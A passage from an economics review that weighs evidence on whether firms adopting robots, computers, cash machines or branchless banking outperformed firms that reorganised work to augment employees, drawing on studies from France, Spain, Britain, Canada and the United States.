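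To separate the effect of automation from that of demand, Aghion and colleagues used the fact that many French firms import machines from particular foreign suppliers. When a supplier becomes more productive, its French customers get better or cheaper machines for reasons unrelated to their own sales. Aghion and colleagues inferred these improvements from the suppliers' success in other European countries. Firms that bought 10% more machinery as a result had about 4% more jobs and 3% more sales. Across their analyses, automation was also associated with higher profits and lower consumer prices.

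This is the best evidence that buying machines makes a firm grow, and it covers profit too. It is less clear that the firms were replacing workers, because labour's share did not change. A food factory that replaces an old conveyor with a faster one hasn't taken a task away from anyone. Bonfiglioli and colleagues suggested that counting such machines explains why the two teams disagreed about jobs. When they widened their definition from robots to other machines for lifting, loading and welding, they could no longer distinguish the effect on employment from zero.

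Aghion and colleagues also found that when a firm automated, its competitors lost jobs, but employment in the whole industry rose, mainly in industries that faced strong competition from imports. As in the example above where adopters win orders from foreign firms, a French manufacturer that automates in such an industry may take work mainly from factories abroad, whose workers French employment figures don't include.

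Baksy and colleagues used survey data that a publishing company sells to advertisers, collected by telephone from about 27,000 British factories between 2005 and 2023. Plants had about 6% more jobs than others in their industry four years after buying their first computer-controlled machine tools, and about 8% more four years after buying their first robots. The differences were slightly smaller, but still clear, when the researchers compared adopters only with plants that would adopt later, which were probably more like them.

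Baksy and colleagues found no sign that adopters took business from their rivals. Employment at other plants in the same narrowly defined industry rose by about 3% after a plant bought machine tools, and did not clearly change after a plant bought robots. Lower prices may have brought in new customers for everyone, or rivals may have learned from the adopter, but one plant's new machine tools are unlikely to have raised employment by 3% across all its competitors. Growing demand for the industry's products probably explains at least some of the increase, though the researchers saw no sign of unusual growth beforehand. They had no data on sales or profit, so the study shows only that adopters grew in size.

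### Is there an early dip?

On average, firms showed little sign of the early disruption that Holmes and colleagues described. British plants increased employment by about 5% in the year they adopted robots. In France, value added per worker rose after firms imported their first robots. Spanish firms had made about half of their output gain by the first survey in which they reported robots, and the rest came over the next four years.

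Most of these studies could easily have missed a dip, though. The Spanish firms reported on robots only every four years, and Acemoglu and colleagues compared only 2010 with 2015. In either study, a firm that lost money for eighteen months while its engineers fixed the software would appear to have done well throughout. Employment is also a poor guide to early trouble, since a plant with unreliable robots may hire extra people to keep up with its orders.

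Averages can also hide failures. Of the 644 Spanish adopters, 177, more than a quarter, later stopped using robots. Koch and colleagues found that smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop, but found no other clear difference between the firms that stopped and those that continued. Some may simply have dropped a product that needed robots, but the share that stopped suggests that adopting them was risky.

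The advantage may also depend on the period. Total factor productivity held up better at Spanish robot users than at other firms before the financial crisis, but from 2007 to 2014 firms without robots did markedly better. Koch and colleagues did not explain the reversal. A firm with expensive machines may suffer more when orders collapse, because it can't reduce the cost of its robots the way it can reduce wages by laying off workers, but this is only a guess.

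### Fewer managers in Canada

Few studies of robots have data on how firms organised work. *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, a Canadian study by Dixon, Hong and Wu, is an exception because it links import records to a government survey of how workplaces were run.

As in Europe, firms that invested in robots had more employees. But they had fewer managers, because they hired fewer and more of the existing ones left. Each remaining supervisor was responsible for more people. Dixon, Hong and Wu's explanation is that managers spend much of their time checking other people's work, and a robot repeats the same weld all day without tiring or cutting corners, so its work needs less checking.

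The remaining managers also lost some authority. Decisions about training moved down to ordinary employees, while decisions about which production technology to buy moved up to the owners or head office. Giving workers control over training moves a firm towards being augmentation-first, but taking the choice of machines away from the people in the plant seems to do the opposite, especially if operators' knowledge of the machines is as valuable as the factory studies suggest.

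The types of jobs changed too. Employment fell among workers with trade qualifications, such as machinists, and rose among those with less education and those with university degrees. More employees joined and more left, so the growth in total employment does not mean that firms kept their existing workers. For example, a firm that dismissed thirty machinists and hired twenty packers and fifteen engineers would show a net gain of five jobs.

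Dixon, Hong and Wu also asked whether firms bought robots to save on wages. In the survey, managers rated how important various goals were to their general business strategy. Investment in robots was associated with more emphasis on the quality of products and services, but not with more emphasis on reducing labour costs.

The results on employment are fairly solid because they come from tax records for 168,729 firms. The results on managers, authority and motives are much less solid, because only 48 of the workplaces in the survey adopted robots during the period. The survey question on motives was also about strategy in general, not about why the firm had bought a robot. A manager who wanted robots to reduce faulty welds, and also expected to need fewer welders, could honestly have put quality first.

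### What firms say they want from robots

In the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, 67% of robot users, weighted by number of workers, said they had adopted robots to automate tasks that workers did. That share was higher than for any other technology in the survey, including AI (54%) and specialised software (31%). Acemoglu and colleagues found that quality was the most common reason across all technologies, cited by about 70% of users. Quality was also the top reason in a 1991 survey of American manufacturers, followed by lower labour costs.

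Firms could choose several reasons, and many did. If robot users cited quality as often as other firms, at least 37% of them must have given both reasons. This overlap makes sense because a machine often improves quality by doing the task instead of a person. A firm that installs a painting robot to get an even coat has automated the painter's task, whether or not it wanted to save the painter's wage.

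The survey is less useful for telling automation-first firms from augmentation-first ones. Besides automation and quality, firms could choose upgrading old processes, expanding their range of products, meeting industry standards or "other" as a goal. The survey had no option for making workers better at their jobs or for cutting the wage bill. A firm that bought robots to free its welders for harder work would have had to tick "automate tasks", and so would a firm that planned to dismiss its welders.

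Most adopters said the technology had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were divided between increases and decreases. Managers were judging the effect of the technology itself and may not have counted jobs that came from new orders, which may explain why their answers seem to contradict the 10% growth in Spain and France.

### What a robot purchase reveals about strategy

Some robot buyers look like automation-first firms. Labour's share fell at robot buyers in both Spain and France, and production workers became a slightly smaller part of the average French buyer's workforce. Among Spanish firms of the same size, those with more university graduates were less likely to buy robots, perhaps because they had fewer simple tasks to automate. We would not expect this if firms mainly bought robots to support highly skilled staff.

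But many adopters also changed how they worked. Koch and colleagues found that after Spanish firms adopted robots, they reported more new methods of organisation, a category that includes changes in how they organised their workforce. The survey did not record whether these changes gave workers more skill and authority or less, so the firms could be either automation-first or augmentation-first.

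Reorganisation may also come long after the first purchase. When British plants bought their first computer-controlled machine tools, the share of production workers in their workforce did not change. When plants that already had such machines bought more, that share fell by about eight percentage points over six years, while total employment grew by 9% within four years. Baksy and colleagues think that firms first fit a new machine into their existing work, then redesign the work as they understand the machine better. If so, some firms that look automation-first are still learning how to use their machines. The later redesign may also shift jobs from the shop floor to engineering and design, which does not necessarily help machinists.

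A firm that bought robots therefore probably gave some tasks to machines, but the purchase doesn't show how it organised the remaining work. If adopters grew by 20% on average, automation-first and augmentation-first firms may each have grown by 20%. Alternatively, half of the adopters may have been automation-first and shrunk by 10%, while the other half were augmentation-first and grew by 50%. In that case, the popular claim would be right about firms that only replaced workers, even though adopters grew on average.

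The data show no sign of a split that extreme, and it would be surprising if such large losses were common among firms that chose to invest. Ruling it out would require data on when each firm bought robots and how it organised work before and after. Dixon, Hong and Wu had such data, but their 48 adopters are too few to divide by strategy and compare growth with any confidence.

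## Did computers pay more in firms that reorganised work?

In the late 1980s and 1990s, large American firms seem to have gained more from computers if they also gave workers and teams more say over how they worked. British establishments got more out of their computers after American companies took them over. Unlike most research on robots, some of these studies recorded how firms organised work as well as what they bought. But firms that reorganised around computers often did so with fewer clerks and middle managers, so the findings don't show that augmenting workers worked better than replacing them.

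### The productivity paradox

American firms bought huge numbers of computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet the country's productivity grew more slowly after 1973 than before. Economists called this the productivity paradox. In 1987 the economist Stephen Roach contrasted the rapid rise in computer spending with flat productivity, and Robert Solow, another economist, said the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to the National Academies' *Organizational Linkages* (1994), people who believed in the paradox accepted that computers had improved many goods and services, but worried that computers had not raised productivity and, with it, the competitiveness of American industry.

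Erik Brynjolfsson reviewed the early research in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology* (1993). Some firms had done very well with computers and others had failed badly, and several statistical studies had found low returns. He considered four explanations. Official statistics might miss quality improvements, the benefits might arrive late, some firms might gain only by taking business from others, or managers might be buying computers that didn't pay.

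Arithmetic explains part of the puzzle. Suppose computers account for 1% of what an economy spends on labour and capital, and firms add 20% to their stock of computers each year. By the standard method, computers would then contribute 1% × 20%, or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. A contribution that small is hard to detect in national figures, even if every computer earns back its cost.

Data on individual firms soon provided better evidence. In *Is information systems spending productive*, Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that a dollar of computer capital added more to a large firm's output than a dollar of other capital. The return on computers was highest in firms that were already earning a lot for their shareholders. This could mean that good managers used computers well, or that computers helped make those firms profitable.

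This mostly refuted the idea that computers were useless to the firms that bought them, but it did not explain why some firms got more from them than others. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (1998) pointed out in *Beyond the productivity paradox* that firms that looked alike and spent about the same on computers could have very different productivity.

A case in *Beyond Computation* (2000), a review by the same two economists, suggests why. A maker of medical products, given the pseudonym MacroMed, bought computer-controlled equipment so that it could offer more variety. Its workers had learned to avoid stopping a machine to change products, which made sense with the old equipment. They kept doing this with the new machines, out of ingrained habit rather than sabotage according to Brynjolfsson and Hitt, which wasted the machines' flexibility and filled the factory with half-finished goods.

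MacroMed eventually moved the equipment to a new site and staffed it with a hand-picked group of young employees who didn't know the old methods. Productivity rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. Competitors could have bought the same machines, so the company was hiding how it used them. The case is good evidence for reorganisation, but it fits poorly with the popular view of augmentation because the company succeeded by bypassing its experienced workers.

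### Computers and decentralised work

*Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2002) examined whether such cases were typical by combining a 1995–96 survey of large American firms with records of their computers and accounts from 1987 to 1994. The sample had about 300 manufacturing and service firms.

Managers answered survey questions about work at a typical site. A firm scored higher if it used self-managing teams and employee-involvement groups more, if it encouraged teamwork through training and promotion, and if workers rather than managers decided the pace and method of work. A high score fairly closely matches how an augmentation-first firm assigns decision rights. The score gives little information about why the firm bought computers or how many people it dismissed.

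Bresnahan and his co-authors looked for complementarity between computers and decentralisation in two ways. If computers are worth more in a decentralised firm, decentralised firms should buy more of them, and firms with both should produce more than the separate effects of each would predict. Both patterns appeared in the data, and they also appeared for a third change, the introduction of new products and services. Firms that made these changes tended to employ more skilled workers.

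The first test could wrongly indicate complementarity if firms bought computers and set up teams together because both were fashionable, or because they had money to spend. The second test needs firms that made one change without the other. As in the car plant survey, such firms may be rare, and they may be unusual in other ways.

In their 1998 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that firms combining computers with decentralised work were about 5% more productive than firms that did neither. For a firm with $100 million of value added and $10 million of profit, producing 5% more from the same measured inputs could add $5 million a year, raising profit by half, if the firm could sell the extra output at the same price. But the measured inputs leave out much of what the firm spent on reorganising. If that had cost $50 million, the extra $5 million a year would be a 10% return, which is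 decent but not a reason to expect rivals to go out of business.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt also warned that firms can be worse off if they buy computers without adopting new ways of working. Such a loss would be the strongest evidence for the popular claim, but complementarity doesn't require it. Here are two invented patterns, with productivity set at 100 for a firm that neither bought computers nor reorganised work.

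| | Neither | Decentralised work only | Computers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computers alone help a little** | 100 | 101 | 101 | 105 |
| **Computers alone hurt** | 100 | 101 | 98 | 105 |

In both rows, firms that use computers and reorganise work are 5% ahead of firms that do neither, and each change is worth more alongside the other. Firms with only computers fall behind in the second row but not in the first. Bresnahan and colleagues concluded that the changes were complements, which fits either row. The survey of European firms described earlier fits the first row better, because it found that information technology brought benefits even without other changes. So some firms that used computers without reorganising work probably did lose by it, as MacroMed did for a while, but there is little reason to think that they typically did worse than firms with neither.

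Another limitation is that the survey recorded work organisation only once, at the end of the period, so the researchers had to assume that firms that were decentralised in 1995 had been fairly decentralised in 1988. They couldn't compare a firm before and after it reorganised, so better management could also explain the results.

Decentralisation may not be enough. *The extroverted firm*, a later study in the same line of research, argues that firms also need to focus on customers and other outsiders, and that this external focus, decentralised decision rights and computers form a three-way system of complements. One of its examples is the casino company Harrah's, which used computers to track how customers gambled. Because this information was of little use unless someone acted on it, Harrah's also gave service staff incentives to keep the most valuable customers happy.

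### Ten dollars of market value for one dollar of computers

If reorganisation is a valuable investment, it should raise a firm's market value. In *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, Brynjolfsson and Yang used eight years of data on over 1,000 American firms to study how stock market investors valued computers. Each additional dollar of computer capital was associated with up to ten dollars more in market value, a higher valuation than for other kinds of capital.

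Brynjolfsson and Yang suggest that a dollar of computers can add ten dollars to a firm's market value because it comes with other investments that don't appear on the balance sheet. The computers alone are unlikely to be worth that much, since any firm could then get rich by buying them. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on hardware, $2 million on adapting its software, $3 million on training and $4 million on staff time to redesign jobs and procedures. Accountants typically record the hardware as an asset and most of the rest as costs of the year. If investors think the whole project is worth what it cost, the firm's market value rises by $10 million while its recorded assets rise by about $1 million.

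More generally, if a firm makes *m* dollars of unrecorded investment for each dollar of computers, and investors value all of it at cost, then

market value = other assets + (1 + *m*) × computers.

A ratio of ten to one implies that *m* is nine. The ratio measures how much the owners had to pay for besides computers, not the firm's profit. In the example, they spent $10 million and got something worth $10 million.

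If the missing nine dollars are unrecorded investments in training and new ways of working, computers should be associated with more market value in firms that have made those changes. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, found that firms with decentralised practices of the kind measured in the survey had higher valuations, and that firms with both these practices and more computers had disproportionately higher valuations.

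Causation could also run the other way, because a firm whose share price is rising fast can easily raise money for computers. When the three researchers adjusted for this, their results generally became stronger. The possibility that investors were paying for good management is harder to rule out.

The nine unrecorded dollars mostly pay for changes that are harder to copy than hardware. But if a competent rival can buy the same computers and make the same changes for the same ten dollars, competition will eventually leave both firms with an ordinary return. The valuations show that reorganised firms had valuable assets, but not necessarily that they earned a higher return on their investment.

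Unrecorded investment may also explain why the gains were slow. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the benefits of computers over short periods were about what a normal return would predict, but were two to eight times as large over longer periods. They thought firms needed the extra years to reorganise. This partly supports De Neve and colleagues' forecast that the gains from augmentation come late. It doesn't support the early dip they expect, because the average short-term return was normal.

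In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggested that the capital stock associated with computers might be at least five times as large as the measured one if intangible assets were included. If so, much of the productivity paradox arose because firms were building assets that nobody counted as output, which made their productivity look lower than it was.

### American companies in Europe

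After 1995 the paradox seemed to end in the United States but not in Europe. Growth in American output per hour rose from 1.3% a year in 1980–1995 to 2.2% in 1995–2006, while European growth fell from 2.3% to 1.4%, according to figures in *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012). Europe kept up in industries that made computers and semiconductors but fell behind in industries that used them heavily, such as retail, wholesale and finance, even though European firms could buy the same computers at similar prices.

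The United States may have been an easier place to use computers well, with its large market, lighter regulation and many graduates, or American firms may have been managed in ways that suited computers. Bloom and his co-authors separated these explanations by studying American companies outside America. An American-owned establishment in Britain has British customers and workers and follows British regulations, so if it still gets more from its computers, its owner is a more likely explanation than its location.

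In official data on more than 11,000 establishments in Britain since the mid-1990s, American-owned establishments had more computer capital, and got more output from it, than those owned by British firms or other foreign multinationals. The American advantage was largest in the computer-using industries where productivity growth had sped up in the United States.

With everything else held fixed, the model behind this comparison implies that

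% rise in output ≈ (*a* + *s* × *O*) × % rise in computer capital,

where *a* is the effect of computers in any firm, *O* is a measure of how the firm manages its organisation, and *s* shows how much that management adds to the effect. If *s* is above zero, management and computers are complements. As an illustration, let *a* be 0.04. In a firm where *O* is zero, doubling the computers raises output by about 2.8%. In a firm whose management adds another 0.02, it raises output by about 4.2%.

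The British data didn't include management practices, so American ownership was used as a proxy for *O*. But American companies might have bought establishments that already used computers well. To address this selection problem, Bloom and his colleagues compared establishments before and after an American multinational bought them, and did the same for establishments bought by multinationals from other countries.

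Suppose that doubling computers raised output by 3% in both groups before the takeovers, and afterwards raises it by 4% in the establishments with new American owners but still by 3% in the others. As in other difference-in-differences comparisons, fixed advantages can't explain the gap. It also can't come from any upheaval or new money that a foreign takeover brings, since that should affect both groups. A cross-section, which compares different firms at a single time, can't rule out either explanation.

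Computers became more productive after American takeovers but not after other takeovers, although Bloom and colleagues wrote in an early version of the paper that the establishments had been "observationally identical" before the takeovers. This is about as close to an experiment as research on computers in whole firms comes, but the takeovers weren't randomly assigned. American buyers may have been better at spotting establishments that were about to improve, and a new owner changes many things besides the organisation of work, including software, suppliers and products.

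For more direct evidence, Bloom and colleagues used an international survey of management practices at a smaller set of firms in seven European countries. American firms scored higher on "people management", meaning how a firm promotes, rewards, hires and fires. These practices accounted for most of the extra output that American firms got from computers.

Bloom and his colleagues describe the American practices as "tougher". A firm could score well by promoting quickly on merit and also by removing poor performers, so the result is not simply evidence for investing in people. They say only that the American practices were different and complemented computers, and do not assume that they were better in general.

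Their equation assumes that when management raises the effect of computers on output, it lowers the effect of additional labour by the same amount. In a competitive market, where firms hire until another worker would add no more than the wage, labour's share of sales would then fall. This assumption is a simplification to allow estimation, not a finding, but it shows that a firm can be very good at combining computers with people management and still need less labour for what it sells.

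### Skills, unions and the limits of averages

Eve Caroli and John Van Reenen (2001) studied British and French establishments that had decentralised authority, removed layers of management or given workers a wider range of tasks. These changes raised productivity more where the workforce was already more skilled, and they reduced the demand for unskilled workers. Reorganisation had an effect of its own, beyond that of new technology. The larger productivity gains with skilled workers support part of the popular view, but reorganisation did not help unskilled workers.

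Sandra Black and Lisa Lynch (2001) matched a survey of American manufacturing plants to official data on their output. Plants where more non-managers used computers were more productive. Adopting a particular work practice mattered less than how the plant carried it out, and, as with the committees in metalworking plants, the name of a practice was a poor guide to what workers could actually do. Unionised plants that shared decisions and tied pay to results were more productive than similar non-union plants, while unionised plants with traditional labour relations were less productive.

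The most important sceptical study is Cappelli and Neumark's *Do "high-performance" work practices improve establishment-level outcomes?* (2001). It used a nationally representative sample of American establishments, with data from before the new practices became common, so it could control for lasting differences between establishments that a single survey would miss. The practices studied, such as teams and other ways of passing power to employees, raised labour costs per employee, but the evidence that they also raised productivity was statistically weak. They had little overall effect on output per dollar spent on labour.

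That measure is output per worker divided by labour cost per worker, so it stays the same when both rise by the same percentage. Owners can still gain in that case, as the example of a hypothetical firm shows.

| Per worker | Before | Productivity and pay both rise 5% | Only pay rises 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | $100,000 | $105,000 | $100,000 |
| Labour cost | $60,000 | $63,000 | $63,000 |
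| Equipment | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Profit | $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Value added per dollar of labour | $1.67 | $1.67 | $1.59 |

In the middle column, profit rises by a fifth although efficiency by Cappelli and Neumark's measure hasn't changed. But if the training and redesign cost more than $2,000 per worker each year, the firm would have done better not to reorganise work. Cappelli and Neumark's productivity estimates are so uncertain that some firms could easily have been in the last column.

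Cappelli and Neumark concluded that the practices had no clear benefit for employers but didn't appear to harm them either, and that employees probably earned more. So firms could choose to pay people better without necessarily becoming less competitive. This counts against the claim that reorganisation wins markets, and also against the opposite claim, that competition forces firms to treat labour purely as a cost.

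Researchers who believe in complementarity can reasonably reply that a true effect could look weak. An average over all establishments can hide large gains in those that combined the practices with computers and skilled workers. In the study by Ichniowski and colleagues, steel lines similarly gained from a full set of practices but not from single ones. Surveys also measure practices badly, and comparing an establishment with its own past makes this worse, because errors in the answers can be larger than the real changes.

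This reply can't explain every disappointing result, because the evidence for complementarity also comes from narrow samples. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, which covers 6,542 workplaces, points out that the main estimates of Bresnahan and his co-authors rest on about 250 firms. Its much larger and more representative sample gave little evidence that combining redesigned work with computers explained the surge in productivity at the start of the century. Perhaps the combination raises productivity mainly in very large companies, which have more layers of management to remove and more information to pass around, or perhaps the early estimates were too high.

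Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the takeover results, which come from a large sample and don't depend on anyone's answers about teams. But they don't test the effect of teams, so the case for decentralisation in particular still rests mostly on the smaller American survey.

### Fewer clerks and managers

A firm can decentralise work and still replace many workers. Middle managers used to spend much of their time collecting figures from below, summarising them and passing them up, and clerks spent theirs copying and filing. A computer system can do much of this work. If workers can see the figures themselves, they can also make decisions that once went to a supervisor. The firm then has fewer supervisors and clerks, and its other workers have more authority.

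Suppose two insurers install the same system for handling claims. One dismisses 200 of its 300 clerks and lets the other 100 settle claims without a manager's approval. The second retrains all 300, gives them the same authority and uses the time saved to win new customers. In a study like that of Bresnahan and his colleagues, both would score highly for computers and decentralised work, and so both would count as having made the right changes. Only the second fits the popular idea of a firm that used technology to make its workers more valuable instead of replacing them.

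Firms like the first insurer were probably common. Caroli and Van Reenen counted removing layers of management as a form of reorganisation. Black, Lynch and Anya Krivelyova found that American employers with self-managed teams made larger cuts in employment, while those that rotated more of their workers between jobs made smaller ones. Both practices sound like augmentation, and most surveys would add them into the same score.

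In some firms, layoffs may even have been what made computers profitable. Brynjolfsson told strategy+business that many of the productivity gains after the 2008–2009 recession came from investments firms had made over the previous decade, but that firms didn't collect those gains until they laid people off. He suggested that managers may have found it hard to see whether they still needed all their office workers. This is an informed impression rather than an estimate, and layoffs tend to raise output per worker anyway. But if he is right, computers and layoffs were complements in those firms, and a company that kept all its workers without giving them anything new to do got little return on its computers.

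The studies of computers therefore compare reorganised firms with unreorganised ones, and both insurers are in the reorganised group. To learn which insurer did better, a researcher would need to compare firms that had similar computers and gave workers similar authority, and record how many of its original clerks each firm had kept.

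## Did banks that replaced branches and tellers outperform banks that kept them?

Around 2000, new internet-only banks in the United States earned less than new banks with branches, while established community banks gained by adding websites to their existing branches. Since then, customers have moved much of their routine banking to their phones, and a few branchless banks, most notably Nubank in Brazil, have become more profitable than their large competitors. But many others have lost money, and low costs alone don't explain which ones succeeded.

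### How cash machines led to more branches

Bessen found that bank branches in the United States needed fewer tellers once they had cash machines, but banks opened more branches. Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015), using figures from his work, reports that the number of cash machines in the country rose from 60,000 to 352,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000.

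Banks opened more branches when branches became cheaper to run, because more locations could make a profit. In an invented example, a branch pays 20 tellers $30,000 each and spends $400,000 on everything else, for a total of $1 million a year. With cash machines, it needs only 13 tellers. They cost $390,000, the machines cost $60,000, and the total falls to $850,000. A branch in a neighbourhood that would bring in $900,000 a year would have lost $100,000 before the machines, but would now make $50,000.

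Cash machines were probably not the only reason banks opened more branches. American law had long restricted where banks could open them, and governments relaxed those rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Commercial banks added about 10,000 branches during the 1990s, even as the number of banks fell by about 4,000.

Banks also disagreed about how tellers should use their spare time. American Banker's *PC Networks Nudging Tellers into Sales Role* described how Laredo National, a Texas bank, was connecting its branch computers to customers' records so that staff could pay more attention to customers and less to back-office procedures. Other banks doubted that sales-minded tellers were worth having.

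The story has become, in the words of the essayist David Oks, "a minor parable of the economics profession", cited by Acemoglu and the economist David Autor among others. But it is about jobs, and the number of tellers doesn't measure how well banks did. If banks opened branches mainly to take customers from one another, they could have employed as many tellers as before and earned less. A bank that halved its tellers could have earned more, or lost its best customers. Nearly every bank had cash machines by the end of the period, so the national totals don't show which banks used them well.

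### Fewer branches once customers had phones

The number of commercial bank branches in the United States peaked at 90,783 in 2009 and then fell by more than 1% a year. The number of tellers fell from about 560,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, mobile banking became the most common way to use a bank. In surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the share of households with a bank account that mainly used a phone to reach it rose from about 6% in 2013 to 48% in 2023.

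Phones had the opposite effect from cash machines because they reduced customers' need to visit. A cash machine made the branch in the example cheaper to run, but people still had to go there for most other things. If customers with phones stop coming in and the branch's annual revenue falls from $900,000 to $800,000, it no longer covers its $850,000 cost and the bank should close it.

Phones can't fully explain the closures, because branches began to disappear before many people banked on their phones. The financial crisis had just forced many banks to merge or cut costs. Interest rates then stayed close to zero for years, which reduced the value of the cheap deposits that branches collect.

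The banks that closed the most branches did not clearly do best either. Bank of America went from about 6,000 branches in 2009 to about 3,700 in 2024, when its return on equity (profit as a percentage of the owners' capital) was about 10%. JPMorgan Chase announced in 2024 that it would open more than 500 branches within three years, and its return on equity that year was 18%. The two banks differ in so many other ways, from investment banking to the bonds they hold, that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of branches. But it is hard to argue that JPMorgan Chase was losing out to competitors because it kept its branches.

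Branches may also make depositors less likely to leave. Efraim Benmelech, Jun Yang and Michal Zator found that American banks with few branches relative to their deposits had grown faster, but suffered more in the panic of March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. Naz Koont, Tano Santos and Luigi Zingales found that banks with digital platforms lost deposits faster when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. A bank that closes a branch saves rent and wages at once, but might not discover that its depositors have become more likely to leave until interest rates rise or customers panic.

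### One technology on two floors

Banks also had to decide how to organise the work that machines did not take over. In *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) studied two departments of one large bank that introduced the same technology but redesigned their jobs in opposite ways.

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), published by the Boston Fed, describes Cabot Bank, a pseudonym, as one of the 20 biggest banks in the United States, with 2.8 million cheques arriving every day. Competition was forcing it to process them more cheaply. It became one of the first American banks to photograph its cheques and store the images on computers, and it bought software that read the amounts.

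The downstairs department processed ordinary deposits. Clerks used to type the amounts on the cheques and make sure each deposit balanced. The software took over much of the typing, and managers divided the remaining work into narrow jobs. Some people prepared the paper for the scanners, others typed the amounts the software couldn't recognize, and others corrected the deposits that didn't balance.

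The upstairs department dealt with exceptions, such as cheques that would overdraw an account or that a customer had asked the bank not to pay. Clerks had specialised in one kind of exception, partly because only one person at a time could hold a paper cheque. Once clerks could view cheques on screen, managers made each clerk responsible for all the exceptions on a set of accounts. If a customer had stopped a cheque that would also have overdrawn the account, one clerk could now see both problems and decide what to do. This made problem-solving skills more valuable, and Autor and colleagues emphasised the importance of "seeing the whole picture".

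Both departments belonged to the same bank, so differences in ownership or overall management quality can't explain why the jobs changed in opposite directions. Autor and colleagues concluded that computers replace people in tasks that rules can fully describe, and that managers strongly influence, at least in the short run, how the remaining tasks are combined into jobs.

Deciding whether to honour a good customer's cheque, as staff did upstairs, takes judgement and is easier with knowledge of the rest of the account, while typing an amount downstairs requires neither. The bank may well have chosen the more profitable arrangement on both floors, automation-first downstairs and augmentation-first upstairs, so the difference doesn't show that the upstairs managers were enlightened or the downstairs managers short-sighted. The study did not test whether these arrangements were the more profitable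 ones, since it compared jobs and skills and had no rival bank that had broadened the downstairs jobs or narrowed the upstairs ones.

### Different plans for the same tellers

Banks with similar technology also made different choices about their branches. Hunter, Bernhardt and colleagues (2001), in *It's Not Just the ATMs*, interviewed people at two American banks between 1997 and 1999. At both, restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of workers with college degrees. The banks followed different strategies for less skilled jobs, which led to different outcomes, particularly for tellers. Hunter and colleagues concluded that technology makes it possible to reform work but doesn't determine what happens to jobs and pay.

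This supports the view that a bank could choose. It doesn't show which choice was more profitable, because the study tracked jobs and earnings rather than profits, and two banks would be too few for that comparison anyway.

Many banks in the 1990s were under pressure to cut the cost of their branches. *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (Radecki, 1997) reported that large banks found their branch networks increasingly expensive because deposits had stopped growing and competition was intense. One response was to replace traditional branches with supermarket counters.

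Knowledge at Wharton's *Reshaping the Future of Banking* describes a more thorough redesign at a bank that the researchers Patrick Harker and Larry Hunter nicknamed National Bank. The bank moved customers' phone calls from branches to central offices and removed its branch managers. A call centre can answer a question about a balance more cheaply than a branch, but the branch then loses a chance to talk to the customer and may no longer have someone who knows the local businesses.

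In *Retail Banking*, Frei, Harker and Hunter argued that a bank's product is largely the process of serving customers, and that banks are efficient when their technology, staff management and use of capital fit together. This is the complementarity argument again, and it implies that the same call centre could help one bank and harm another, depending on what each did with its remaining branch staff.

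First Union, a large bank based in North Carolina, is the usual example of a redesign that went wrong. In the late 1990s its "Future Bank" programme steered customers away from tellers and towards cash machines and telephones, and many customers resented it. But the bank made bigger mistakes in the same period. In 1998 it paid a very high price for CoreStates, a Philadelphia bank, and lost many customers because it handled the merger badly. That year it also paid about $2.1 billion for The Money Store, which lent to people with poor credit, and it closed most of that business in 2000 at a heavy loss. The Future Bank programme probably made it easier for unhappy customers to leave, but First Union's results would have been poor even if customers had liked the programme.

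### New banks without branches

The closest test of the two strategies compares banks that opened at about the same time, some with branches and some without. In *The Performance of Internet-Based Business Models*, DeYoung (2005) compared 12 internet-only banks that started between 1997 and 2000 with 644 new banks whose customers mainly used branches. His data ended in mid-2001 and covered at most each bank's first two and a half years.

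The case for the internet-only bank was that, without branches, it would spend less on overheads, so it could pay more interest on deposits and charge less for loans. Better rates would attract customers from other banks, and the bank would grow quickly.

Comparing new banks shows the effect of the business model more clearly, because an old bank that closed its branches would still have the customers, loans and habits it had built up with them, and these could affect its profits for years. But new banks usually lose money at first. Earlier research had found that a typical new bank in the 1990s took about nine years to become as profitable as an established one.

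The right-hand column of this table covers the eight banks that were still internet-only at the end. The other four had added branches, been bought or closed voluntarily.

| Average | New banks with branches | All new internet-only banks | Internet-only banks that kept the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 644 | 12 | 8 |
| Profit as a share of assets | −1.3% | −4.3% | −2.4% |
| Profit as a share of owners' capital | −4.7% | −18.4% | −11.1% |
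| Interest paid on deposits | 3.8% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| Interest and fees earned on loans | 8.1% | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Deposits as a share of assets | 78% | 70% | 71% |
| Operating costs as a share of assets | 5.2% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Pay and benefits per worker | $55,000 | $73,000 | $71,000 |
| Yearly growth in assets | 53% | 105% | 124% |

The internet-only banks' plan partly succeeded. They offered customers better rates and grew about twice as fast as the branch banks on average, although a few fast growers accounted for much of that difference. Deposits made up a smaller share of their funding, but they held more deposits in dollars because they were over four times as large.

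The internet-only banks didn't make the expected savings. They spent 1.3% of assets on premises and equipment, while the branch banks spent 0.9%. They also spent about twice as much as the branch banks on a group of other costs that included marketing, payments to cash-machine networks and fees to the firms that maintained their websites. Internet-only banks have to buy advertising because they have no branches for passers-by to notice.

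The internet-only banks didn't save on staff either. After DeYoung adjusted for size, age, types of loan and other differences, they employed about 50 more full-time workers than a branch bank would have, and paid each about $12,000 more a year. Although they had eliminated the teller's job, they are an imperfect example of automation-first firms because they had replaced buildings rather than people.

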